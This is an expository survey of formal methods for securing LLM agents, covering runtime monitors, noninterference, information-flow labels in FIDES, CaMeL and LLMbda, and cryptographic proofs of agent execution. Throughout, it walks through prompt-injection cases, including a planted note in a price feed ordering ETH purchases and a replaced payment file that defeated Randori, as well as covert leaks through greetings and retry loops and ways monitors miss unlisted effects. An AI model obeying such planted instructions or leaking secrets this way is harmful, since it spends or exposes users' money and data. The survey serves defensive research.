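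4. If the solver finds no contradiction, the order goes through and $s_{k+1} = s_k + x$. The solver has checked that this is at most 1.
5. The rule therefore holds after every step, for a run of any length.

The proof makes no assumption about how the model chooses $x$. Step 4 needs care because it infers from "no contradiction" that the next state is safe. Suppose the agent has already bought 1 ETH and requests another. If the translation only records that $s_k = 1$ and $x = 1$, and the rule only requires $s_k \le 1$, there is no contradiction, so the order goes through and the agent has bought 2 ETH. To prevent this, the translation must also include the equation $s_{k+1} = s_k + x$, and the rule must apply to $s_{k+1}$.

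A missing value causes a similar problem. If the request does not specify an amount, the solver looks for any amount that fits the rules, finds 0.5 and reports no contradiction, but the exchange may default to 5. It is safer to check whether the action could lead to a forbidden state, and to block it unless the solver rules this out.

Wu and colleagues aim for every unsafe action to produce a contradiction. For permitted actions, their proof assumes that the real action has exactly the effects the solver checked. That assumption would be false for a Slack message with a link preview. They tested a funds transfer and a 12-round attempt to steal data, and report no successful attacks, no false alarms, and an average of 0.44 milliseconds for the core computation. They present these scenarios as illustrations of the mechanism, not as statistical evidence.

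### A guarantee for any model behaviour

David and colleagues prove a similar result for a more general kind of rule, which they call an alignment contract. Their main example is an agent that a security firm hires out to look for weaknesses in a client's websites. The agent may contact only the client's domain, may only use the web requests GET and HEAD, has a budget of 10,000 requests, and may send its findings only to the operator's dashboard. The monitor admits an event $e$ after the earlier events $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ if it meets five conditions:

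- Its target is within the permitted scope.
- The contract allows this kind of effect.
- The contract does not explicitly forbid it.
- For every limited resource $r$, the total cost stays within the budget: $\mathrm{cost}_r(e) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{cost}_r(e_j) \le B(r)$.
- Every declared flow of data goes to a permitted recipient.

A trace satisfies the contract $C$ if each event meets these conditions when it occurs. In the example, the agent requests a page on the client's site, and the reply redirects it to a similar-looking domain. The monitor allows the first request and blocks the one that would follow the redirect.

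Let $P$ be any finite sequence of events that the agent proposes, and let $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ be the sequence left after the monitor removes the inadmissible events. The theorem is that $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ satisfies $C$ for every $P$. The proof is again by induction, since a refused event leaves the trace unchanged and an admitted event has passed the test that satisfying $C$ requires. The model only supplies $P$, so the result holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. Lean 4 has verified the proof.

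David and colleagues also prove that every trace that breaks a contract has a prefix that breaks it. This is true of any property, since every trace is a prefix of itself. Contracts are enforceable for a stronger reason that follows from their definition, namely that an inadmissible event stays in the trace whatever comes afterwards.

The theorem is about events, and it applies to a real system only under four assumptions. First, the monitor must work correctly and be out of the attacker's reach. Second, every real effect of the kinds the contract covers must appear as an event with the right details. Third, every such event must reach the monitor before it takes effect, and a refusal must prevent it. Fourth, the list of data flows attached to an event must include every disclosure the operator wants to control. Lean has not checked any of these assumptions, because they concern a particular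 installation.

Event descriptions are easy to get wrong. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect which server the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET. A monitor placed before encryption can detect this, but the event format in the example omits the rest of the web address. If opening a certain address on the client's site deletes a record, the monitor will allow that request as an ordinary GET. Similarly, if the description of a Slack message lists only its recipient, the theorem will still be true even though the monitor allows the message with the leaking link.

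David and colleagues explain why inspecting each tool in advance cannot replace monitoring. Suppose a tool runs an arbitrary program and attempts a forbidden action only if that program halts. Deciding whether the tool is harmless would then require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A monitor avoids this problem because it checks each event as it occurs and does not have to predict later ones.

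Blocking a call can itself cause harm. If the trading agent sells BTC to pay for ETH and the monitor then blocks the purchase, every event in the trace is admissible, but the user has sold her BTC and has no ETH. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. To prevent this, the rule has to cover the whole transaction, or the monitor has to be able to undo the sale.

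### Properties that depend on causes and intentions

All the rules so far refer to tool names, amounts, recipients and order. Siu and colleagues want to express what these rules only approximate, namely that an action is what the user wanted and that nobody else commanded it. They define four properties over the execution context (the prompt, history, memory, environment, logins and permissions at one step), and illustrate them with an assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients:

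- Task alignment requires the user's objective to be permissible and the run as a whole to serve it. The assistant violates this if it starts shopping for a new pan because the recipe recommends one.
- Action alignment requires each single action to serve the objective. Switching on the microphone to listen for mentions of ingredients does not serve a request for recipes.
- Source authorisation requires the instructions behind an action to come from an authenticated source. The assistant violates this if text on a recipe website makes it choose a particular payment card.
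- Data isolation requires information to flow only where permissions allow. Telling one user about another user's grocery budget is a violation.

Siu and colleagues test these properties with five oracle functions, which are idealised sources of correct answers. $H_p$ takes the prompt and returns the user's objective. $H_{Tr}$ determines whether the run so far serves that objective, and $H_a$ determines whether the next action does. $I$ identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for the action. $\mathcal{L}$ traces an input back to its sources.

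| Property | Oracle functions | What a record of outputs, calls and results lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | $H_p$, $H_{Tr}$ | What the user meant to permit |
| Action alignment | $H_p$, $H_a$ | Whether this action serves that purpose |
| Source authorisation | $I$, $\mathcal{L}$ | Which input caused the action, who wrote it, and who was logged in |
| Data isolation | $\mathcal{L}$ | Where the information came from and who may receive it |

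In Siu and colleagues' combined definition, the condition on sources has no effect. An action is secure only if $H_a = 1$, and the condition on sources is met if the source is authenticated or if $H_a = 1$, so any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second. For example, they say that paying with the card named by the website serves the purpose of buying ingredients, so $H_a = 1$. The payment is therefore secure under the formula if the other conditions hold, but they count it as a violation. The "or" is useful because a user who says "follow this recipe" wants the website to influence what the assistant does. A working definition would have to distinguish choices the user left to the website, such as the amount of flour, from choices she did not leave to it, such as the card.

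A harness can record some of the missing facts, such as logins, permissions and the service each input came from. The user's purpose is harder to record because, even if the trace includes her prompt, someone has to interpret it. Reasonable people may disagree about whether "order the ingredients" covers a pan. Siu and colleagues suggest approximating these judgements with formal rules or with another language model. If a language model makes the judgement, an attacker can try to influence it.

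No extra label from the harness would show which input caused an action. For example, a user might tell the trading agent to buy 1 ETH if the price is below 2,100 dollars. `price_feed` returns 2,050, along with a planted note telling all trading agents to buy 1 ETH at once. The agent orders 1 ETH. It may have followed the user, the note or both, and the trace is the same in each case. Asking the model is unreliable because its explanation may be wrong. A verifier could delete the note and rerun the model many times on the rest of the transcript, since its output is random, to see how often it still places the order. This test compares runs, as noninterference does. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their formulas, which judge one trace at a time, cannot express such a comparison.

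## Security properties that need a comparison of runs

Suppose the trading agent has two more tools: `balance`, which returns how much money the user has, and `post`, which sends a message to a public chat for traders. The user wants to keep her balance secret. The agent reads a balance of 50,000 dollars and then posts "Good morning". The message contains no number, and nothing in the trace looks suspicious. But if the agent would have posted "Hello" after reading a balance of 500 dollars, anyone who knows this can infer from the greeting that she is rich. A verifier cannot tell from one trace whether the balance influenced the message, because the trace does not show what the agent would have posted with a different balance.

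### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the relevant property, noninterference, in 1982. For a deterministic agent, let $\mathrm{out}(s, p)$ be everything an observer sees when the secret inputs are $s$ and all other inputs are $p$. The agent satisfies noninterference if

$$\mathrm{out}(s_0, p) = \mathrm{out}(s_1, p) \quad \text{for all } s_0, s_1 \text{ and } p.$$

The agent with two greetings violates this, because changing only the balance changes the post. The same definition covers prompt injection if untrusted text replaces the secret and the agent's orders replace what the observer sees. Changing a planted note must then leave the orders unchanged.

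Each rule in the previous section was a set of traces, and an agent satisfied the rule if all its traces were in the set. No set of traces can express noninterference. Suppose three agents each read the user's balance and then post a greeting. Agent A always posts "Good morning", agent B always posts "Hello", and agent C posts "Good morning" if the balance is high and "Hello" otherwise. A and B satisfy noninterference, so the set would have to contain all their traces. But every trace of C is also a trace of A or B, so C would satisfy the rule too, even though it leaks information about the balance.

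Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider defined hyperproperties, which are sets of sets of traces. An agent satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its traces is a member of that hyperproperty. Noninterference is the hyperproperty that contains every set in which any two traces with the same public inputs also have the same public outputs. A monitor that observes one run cannot check noninterference directly, but it can enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every post after the agent calls `balance`.

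### Comparing probabilities

A language model samples its output, so the same agent can post different greetings with the same balance. Suppose it does so with these probabilities:

| | Balance of 50,000 dollars | Balance of 500 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| "Good morning" | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "Hello" | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Both greetings are possible with both balances, so comparing the possible outputs reveals no difference. An observer who initially considers the two balances equally likely and sees "Good morning" should nevertheless raise the probability that the user is rich to $0.8/(0.8 + 0.3)$, or about 73 per cent. If the balance stays the same for ten days and the agent posts "Good morning" on eight of them, the odds rise to

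$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{8} \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{2} \approx 209 \text{ to } 1.$$

Probabilistic noninterference therefore requires both balances to produce the same distribution of outputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, use a version that permits a small difference $\delta$. In simplified notation, it is

$$\sup_{p}\; \sup_{s_0, s_1}\; d\left(\mu_{p, s_0},\, \mu_{p, s_1}\right) \le \delta.$$

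$\mu_{p,s}$ is the distribution over everything that leaves the agent, including its final answer. The distance $d$ can be total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the two greetings, this distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$. Setting $\delta = 0$ requires the distributions to be equal. The definition compares raw bytes, so it also covers a message that encodes or paraphrases the balance, and it doesn't need a list of possible disguises.

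Testing cannot prove that an agent satisfies this definition. If the agent produces "Good morning" in 52 of 100 runs with one balance and 47 of 100 runs with the other, the difference may be due to chance or a small leak. Even a perfect match would leave other balances and instructions untested. Researchers therefore try to control how information moves inside the system.

### Labels that follow the data

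Information-flow control labels each piece of data and calculates the labels of everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in FIDES, a Microsoft system for running agents. The simplest labels record whether data is public or secret, and trusted or untrusted. Combined data takes the stricter label in each respect, so combining public, untrusted text with secret, trusted text produces secret, untrusted text. This operation on labels is the join, written $\sqcup$.

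A label can also list who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists. If the user and her adviser may read her balance, and the adviser and a broker may read a market report, then only the adviser may read a text that draws on both.

The basic loop works as follows:

1. Each tool labels its results. `price_feed` might return a trusted price together with an untrusted note.
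2. The harness adds the results to the conversation, whose label becomes the join of the labels of all its messages.
3. The model's output receives the label of everything the model read, since the harness cannot tell which parts influenced it.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy. An important action such as placing an order must be trusted. If a tool sends data, every recipient must be allowed to read that data.
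5. The result of the call receives the join of the labels of the call and of any stored data the tool may have read. Stored data that the tool may have changed receives the same label.

With this loop, the note makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy blocks every order, including the one the user wanted. FIDES avoids this by storing the note in a variable and giving the model the variable's name instead of the note. The model still receives the price, the conversation remains trusted, and the order for 1 ETH goes through.

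If the task requires information from the note, the main model can ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the note and answer a question. That answer also goes into a variable. If the harness only permits the answers "yes" and "no", a policy may let the main model see the answer, because an attacker then controls only one bit. That bit can still be harmful, for example if the question is whether to buy something.

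In tests on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES with its policies switched on. However, without attacks, FIDES completed 52.5 per cent of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8 per cent for the ordinary agent. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An operator who does not know the attacks in advance may label some fields wrongly.

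### A leak through a branch that is not taken

Information can also flow through a program's choices. In the following program, the balance is secret and everything else starts out public:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > 10000: tmp  = False
if tmp:             rich = False
if rich:            post("Good morning")
```

Suppose a tracker applies a sensible rule: when the program assigns a variable inside a branch whose condition is secret, the variable becomes secret. It also refuses to post inside such a branch. The two balances then lead to these runs:

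| | Balance of 50,000 dollars | Balance of 500 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Third line | `tmp` becomes false and secret | Branch skipped; `tmp` stays true and public |
| Fourth line | Branch skipped; `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| Fifth line | The program posts "Good morning" | The program posts nothing |

The post reveals the balance, but the tracker allows it because `rich` is labelled public. In the first run, the program skips the assignment to `rich`, so the tracker never changes that label. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands found it in the interpreter of CaMeL, a well-known defence against prompt injection.

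Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan introduced one remedy, which is to stop the program when it is about to change a public variable inside a secret branch. The program now stops at the third line if the balance is 50,000 dollars and finishes without posting if it is 500 dollars. An observer who sees only the chat sees nothing in either case, but one who can tell whether the program was stopped or finished still learns something about the balance. A guarantee that permits this leak is called termination-insensitive.

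### Explicit secrecy in FIDES

FIDES does not track leaks through choices. Instead of noninterference, Costa and colleagues claim a weaker property called explicit secrecy, and they assume that the model is deterministic. Take the steps of an actual run, and let $g$ be the combined effect of these fixed steps on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any stored data $d_1$ and $d_2$,

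$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2).$$

The definition requires that repeating the same steps with different secrets have the same public effect. The agent with two greetings satisfies it, because posting "Good morning" has the same effect whatever the balance. The definition does not compare this run with the one in which the agent chooses "Hello". Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially ban tools that may write public data once any call may have read a secret.

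The formal definition also does not rule out an even simpler leak. Suppose the agent reads the balance and posts "50000". The conversation is not part of the stored data, so the text "50000" is a fixed argument of the second call. That call would still post "50000" if it were repeated with a different balance, so the run satisfies the definition. FIDES would block this post if the balance had the right label, because the model's output inherits that label, so the mechanism is stricter here than the property that is supposed to describe it.

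Garby and colleagues say FIDES has a noninterference theorem for a specific agent loop, but acknowledge that its confidentiality guarantee is explicit secrecy. The loop's tools can vary, but its control structure is fixed. The guarantee does not cover an agent that writes and runs its own program.

### Plans written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the tool calls.

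The trading agent's plan could use the quarantined model to extract the price, then order 1 ETH if the price is below 2,100 dollars. A planted note cannot change the order to 50 ETH, because the privileged model wrote the amount into the plan before the agent fetched the note. The note may still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong price.

CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to those for fixed loops. According to Garby and colleagues, its designers call a formal treatment a crucial direction for further work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using the system in companies, explains that Python makes such a treatment difficult because variables can change type during a run, errors can redirect the program, and code can inspect itself. These features make programs harder to analyze before they run and prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

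Garby and colleagues also found a leak outside the interpreter. When a plan fails, an ordinary Python loop that does not track labels requests another attempt. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. A termination-insensitive guarantee would allow a one-bit leak, but the loop lets an attacker repeat the test. Twenty bits can identify any whole-dollar balance from 0 to 1,048,575. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

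### A language that includes the conversation

To cover agents that write their own code, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language with a precise mathematical definition. It extends the lambda calculus, in which programs consist of functions and their application to arguments. The program's state is the current conversation with the model, a list of messages with one label for the whole list. These constructs use or change the conversation and the labels:

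- `send e` computes the value of `e`, appends it to the conversation, and joins its label to the conversation's label.
- `recv` samples a reply from the model, appends it, translates it into an expression of the language and runs that expression. The reply can therefore be a program, and everything it computes inherits the conversation's label.
- `fork e` runs `e` and then restores the conversation as it was before, keeping only the value of `e`.
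- `clear` empties the conversation.
- `assert l e` stops the program if the label of `e` is stricter than `l` allows.
- `endorse l e` relabels the value of `e` as more trusted, without making a secret public.

Developers can program a quarantined model in this language without a special construct. A function `quarantine` can fork the conversation, clear the copy, send it the untrusted text and receive a reply. The reply is untrusted, but the main conversation never contains the text itself. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architectures.

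The trading agent's plan might look like this, in simplified notation:

```
let price = quarantine("Return only the price: " + price_feed("ETH")) in
let cheap = endorse trusted (price < 2100) in
if cheap then place_order("buy 1 ETH") else "no order"
```

Without `endorse`, the comparison would be untrusted, and so would everything inside the branch. If `place_order` asserted that its input was trusted, the program would stop, and the agent could never trade on the price. With `endorse`, the note can influence one bit, which determines whether the agent buys 1 ETH. The attacker still cannot make the agent order 50, but if ETH costs 2,300 dollars and the note makes the quarantined model return 1,900, the agent buys when it should not. Because `endorse` is explicit, a reviewer can find where the program takes this risk.

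The rule against changing public data inside a secret branch also applies to the conversation. If a program sends the model a message only when a secret condition is true, and the conversation is still public, the interpreter stops it. Otherwise the absence of the message would reveal that the condition was false.

### Noninterference when some runs stop

A stopped program produces no result, so the probabilities of its results may add up to less than 1. Garby and colleagues call such an assignment of probabilities a subdistribution. Requiring equal subdistributions would be too strict for a termination-insensitive guarantee, because a secret may affect whether the program stops. They first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but this turned out to be the wrong definition. An example shows the difficulty:

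| | Balance of 50,000 dollars | Balance of 500 dollars | Common bound $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good morning" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "Hello" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No result | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The program picks "Hello" or "Good morning" with probability 0.5 each, whatever the user's secret balance. It then stops some "Hello" runs before they finish if the balance is large, and some "Good morning" runs if it is small. The balance affects only whether the program finishes. Yet among finished runs, "Good morning" appears about 71 per cent of the time with the larger balance and 44 per cent with the smaller one.

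The definition they adopted calls two subdistributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ compatible if some subdistribution $\omega$ gives every result at least as much probability as either of them:

$$\mu \le \omega, \qquad \nu \le \omega, \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1.$$

The last column of the table shows that these two are compatible. The earlier greetings, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 against 0.3 and 0.7, are incompatible because any common bound would need at least 0.8 for "Good morning" and 0.7 for "Hello", which add up to 1.5, more than the maximum of 1.

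Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI) requires that if two starting points look the same to an observer, they lead to compatible subdistributions of what that observer can see. Garby and colleagues prove it for every program in the language without `endorse`, including programs that run code the model wrote, and for observers at every label level. If a program always finishes, the two distributions must be equal. Otherwise, the total variation distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the example, both are 0.2, so the leak is as large as the theorem allows.

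The proof constructs the common bound with a second way of running programs. Whenever a computation acquires a label that the observer may not see, this version skips it and returns an empty value. The argument then has three steps:

1. Skipping never makes an observable result less likely, because a skipped computation cannot stop the program. The new distribution is therefore an upper bound on the original one.
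2. The skipping version never uses the hidden data, so both starting points produce the same distribution.
3. The probabilities in this distribution add up to at most 1, so it is the common bound that the definition requires.

When a program uses `endorse`, untrusted data may affect trusted results, as the program's author intended. A separate theorem shows that secrets remain protected in the same termination-insensitive sense, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and however the program uses `endorse`.

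### The interpreter that the proofs describe

A proof about a language gives little assurance about a program that implements the language incorrectly. Garby and colleagues wrote both the proofs and the interpreter in Lean. To make the interpreter a deterministic function, they give it an oracle, which takes the number of a model call and the conversation so far and returns a reply. Numbering tool calls solved the same problem for `price_feed`. The proofs treat the oracle as an arbitrary function, while in live use its replies come from requests to a real model.

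Another theorem shows that running the interpreter produces exactly the distribution of results that the language's definition specifies, provided that the oracle's replies have the model's probabilities and are independent of one another. The security theorem therefore applies to the program that calls the model. Garby and colleagues believe that this is the first formally verified harness for an LLM.

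The proofs do not cover the code that makes the network request, and they hold only if the model's reply depends on nothing but the conversation it receives. A provider that remembered a user's earlier conversations would break this assumption, because the next reply could draw on a secret from an old conversation even after `clear` had emptied the local one.

### The banking test

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks to test whether such a language is practical. Randori first practises on artificial data, where a failed attempt cannot add untrusted text to the conversation. It then writes a final plan and runs it once on the real account. The plan may contain `endorse`, but the model writes the plan before any real tool result could influence it.

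The evaluation paired 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times on each of three models. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. In 97 of the pairs, the attack needed tool calls or file reads that a plan for the user's task would never contain. Planning in advance defeats most such attacks without any labels. The last column below covers the other 47 pairs, where the plan might allow the attack.

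| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks resisted in the 47 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 139 of 141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 63.4% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 60.2% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 56.2% | 141 of 141 |
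| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 134 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 141 of 141 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and roughly twice as many as CaMeL with them. But the comparison favours Randori because its tools have looser policies. For example, its tool for scheduling a payment requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient. For tasks without attacks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about 19 to 27 percentage points either side of the estimates. The table excludes some of CaMeL's attacked runs because they did not finish.

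The test provides even less evidence of how much security the labels add. With its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted 279 of 282 attacks in the harder pairs, or 98.9 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for Randori. Because CaMeL does this well without the checks, the benchmark leaves little room to show improvement. The case for the labels rests mainly on the theorem, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

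Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a text file. The attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorses the file's contents, so the check on the payment passes. Blocking all untrusted payment details would prevent the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from making the payment the user asked for.

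The theorem does not restrict a plan's use of `endorse`. A developer can limit the influence of an endorsed value by mapping it to a short list of $n$ options, since the choice carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. The developer must also label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. Garby and colleagues treat tools and data sources as part of the program, and acknowledge that a better model would include interactions with real outside services.

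### A yardstick for defences that do not meet it

PACE, the defence of Li and colleagues, protects existing agents by checking each tool call just before it runs. It cannot observe what happens inside the model or the tools. Li and colleagues use noninterference to measure what such a defence does not protect against, and do not claim that PACE satisfies this property.

One reason is that the definition compares distributions, so a finite sample cannot conclusively establish even a violation. A proof would need an adequate model of both runs, which a tool's code does not provide. Their example is an add-on that sends email. Its code always calls `send_email(body)`, and written instructions tell the language model how to compose the body. The code is the same whether the instructions prescribe a fixed template or tell the model to copy in a password.

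Li and colleagues state this as a theorem about reviewing add-ons before installation. Suppose a review gives the same verdict on the safe and leaking versions of an add-on, and an attacker can find a situation in which the leaking version does leak. Any rule that relies on this verdict and never permits a leak larger than $\delta$ must keep monitoring both versions. The theorem does not apply to a review that can distinguish them.

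For each call, PACE draws a graph of the recorded paths by which protected data or untrusted text could reach a harmful effect, and selects an intervention that cuts them. It also checks whether the user's request authorises the effect. The proofs cover only paths in the graph, which may miss a path if the model paraphrases a secret or spreads it over several messages. Refusals can also leak information. If PACE blocks a post only when it contains the balance, an observer who notices the refusal learns that the balance was in the post. Li and colleagues prove no limit on this leak for any value of $\delta$.

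The paper also tests a different configuration from the one in its strongest theorem. If the user's request authorises a call that the path check blocked, this version can restore the call, which may leave the path open. In the worst group of AgentDojo attacks, it reduced the attack success rate from 48 per cent to zero with a Qwen model, from 99.84 to 5.09 per cent with a DeepSeek model, and from 100 to 8.11 per cent with a GPT model.

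## Proving that an output came from a declared agent

A noninterference proof for an interpreter protects the user only if the host runs that interpreter. When an untrusted host shows her an order for 1 ETH, she first needs evidence that her agent produced it. Grigor and colleagues' authentication scheme defines what this evidence must establish and builds it from separate proofs about the model and each tool.

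### Requirements for a proof

The scheme begins with the set of messages that count as authentic. Let $\mathrm{ValidTrace}_{\mathcal{A}}(\tau)$ be a polynomial-time test of whether $\tau$ is a valid trace of the agent $\mathcal{A}$. A message $m$ belongs to the language of authentic outputs if it occurs in some valid trace as a text output or a tool input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}} = \{\, m \in \Sigma^* \mid \exists \tau : \mathrm{ValidTrace}_{\mathcal{A}}(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } m \text{ is some } y^{(j)} \text{ or } x_i^{(j)} \text{ in } \tau \,\}.$$

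Tool inputs belong in this set because a tool's operator may want evidence too. For example, the exchange could refuse to fill "buy 1 ETH" until the host shows that the agent requested it.

The scheme has two algorithms. The host runs $\mathsf{Prove}$, which takes a message $m$ and a trace $\tau$ and produces a proof $\pi$. The user, the exchange or any other verifier runs $\mathsf{Verify}$, which takes $m$ and $\pi$ and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Grigor and colleagues define four properties:

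- Completeness (Definition 5.2): for every valid trace $\tau$ and every $m \in \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$, the verifier accepts the proof that $\mathsf{Prove}$ makes from $m$ and $\tau$, with probability 1.
- Soundness (Definition 5.3): no polynomial-time host can produce a message $m \notin \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$ and a proof that the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- Minimal disclosure (Definition 5.4): the verifier learns nothing from the proof about a particular sensitive value, such as the host's password for the model service, beyond what she could work out from $m$ and the agent's published description.
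- Zero-knowledge (Definition 5.5): the verifier learns nothing at all except that $m$ is a valid output.

The definition of zero-knowledge uses a simulator, an efficient algorithm that receives $m$ but no trace and produces imitation proofs. If no efficient observer can distinguish the imitations from real proofs, then real proofs reveal nothing about the trace. But Definition 5.5 gives the simulator no secret, so a host could run it to get a convincing proof for any message in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$ without running the agent. Cryptographers usually avoid this by giving the simulator something the host lacks, such as a secret used to generate the system's public parameters.

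### From proofs of steps to a proof of the run

A trace can contain dozens of calls to different services, and no single kind of evidence suits them all. Grigor and colleagues therefore assume a separate proof system for each component. A tool's proof shows that the input $x$ led to the result $r$, and the model's proof shows that the transcript $h$ led to the output $y$ and the requested calls $C$. A proof might be a notary-signed record of a web exchange or a statement from isolated hardware.

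$\mathsf{Prove}$ makes one of these proofs for every call in the trace and bundles them. $\mathsf{Verify}$ accepts the bundle if every component proof is valid, the transcript it rebuilds from them is consistent, and $m$ appears as an output in the trace. Theorem 5.6, the composition theorem, states that if each component's proof system is complete and sound against a class of adversaries, the combined scheme is complete and sound against

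$$\mathsf{Adv}_{\mathsf{A}} = \mathsf{Adv}_{\mathsf{Core}} \cap \bigcap_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathsf{Adv}_t.$$

The intersection contains only the adversaries that every component can withstand. In VeriTrade, evidence about prices depends on isolated hardware, and evidence about the model depends on a notary. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who has compromised the hardware, even if the notary is honest. Adding a tool with a new kind of evidence can shrink the class of adversaries the theorem covers but cannot enlarge it.

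Completeness follows because an honest run gives valid component proofs and a consistent transcript. The argument for soundness goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose the verifier accepts a message that is not in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$.
2. She has checked that the transcript is consistent and that the message occurs in the trace. If every component proof were also true, the trace would be valid and the message would be in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$.
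3. At least one component proof must therefore be a forgery.
4. The probability of at least one forgery is at most the sum of the probabilities of the individual forgeries. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the forgeries are independent.

Take a run with 32 model calls, each followed by three tool calls, so that there are 96 tool calls and 128 component proofs. If the host can forge each one with probability at most $2^{-128}$, then

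$$\Pr[\text{at least one forgery}] \le (32 + 96) \times 2^{-128} = 2^{7} \times 2^{-128} = 2^{-121},$$

or about 4 in $10^{37}$. The sum stays negligible as long as the number of calls is at most polynomial in the security parameter.

The $2^{-121}$ bound does not include the chance that an assumption is false. If there is one chance in 10,000 that someone has stolen the notary's signing key, the user's real risk is about one in 10,000. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which describes a similar architecture for checking agents' actions, includes such risks in its bound, as named terms for assumptions about the deployment, such as the assumption that the trace is complete. An operator still has to estimate these terms, but a reader can see that they account for most of the bound.

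### Steps spliced from two genuine runs

Valid component proofs would not be enough without the check on the transcript. Suppose Alice and Carol use the same trading agent through the same host. Alice's limit is 2,100 dollars, Carol's is 2,900, and ETH costs 2,300. Carol's agent buys and Alice's does not. The host wants to charge Alice for a purchase, so it joins the first step of her run to the second step of Carol's:

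| | Alice's run | Carol's run | Spliced trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Buy below 2,100 | Buy below 2,900 | Buy below 2,100 |
| Step 0 | `price_feed("ETH")` returns "2300" | `price_feed("ETH")` returns "2300" | Alice's step, with a genuine proof |
| Step 1 | "The price is too high." | `place_order("buy 1 ETH")` | Carol's step, with a genuine proof |

Every component proof in the last column is genuine, but the verifier detects the splice by rebuilding what the model should have read before step 1: Alice's instruction followed by the price. The proof for step 1 shows that the model read a transcript with a limit of 2,900 dollars. The two texts differ, so the verifier rejects the trace.

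In general, the verifier must check that the first transcript is permitted, that each model proof refers to exactly the rebuilt transcript $h^{(j)}$, that each requested call has a matching tool proof, and that the update rule turns these results into $h^{(j+1)}$. Grigor and colleagues require consistency but don't list these conditions. If the verifier took the first transcript from the host instead of from Alice, the host could submit Carol's whole run.

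A splice can still pass if the transcripts are identical. Suppose both users set a limit of 2,900 dollars, and by chance the model buys for Carol and declines for Alice. Carol's order then fits Alice's transcript. To prevent this, Alice could choose a random session number and have the harness include it in every request. Another approach is to link the proofs. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers an agent's whole execution with recursive proofs, which can attest to earlier proofs as well as to new computation.

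*TessPay* (2026), a payment system for agents, collects proofs of the delegation, the model calls and the tool calls in one document, together with a hash that identifies the agent and its code version. It then publishes a hash that commits to the whole document. This prevents later changes to the document, but a host could commit to a spliced trace as easily as a genuine one, so somebody still has to compare the transcripts.

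### The Agent Identity Document

To run $\mathsf{Verify}$, the user needs to know which model and tools the agent should have and how to check evidence about each. Grigor and colleagues put this information into an Agent Identity Document (AID):

$$\mathrm{AID} = \big( (\widehat{\mathsf{Core}}, \hat{V}_{\mathsf{Core}}),\ \{(\hat{t}, \hat{V}_t)\}_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \big).$$

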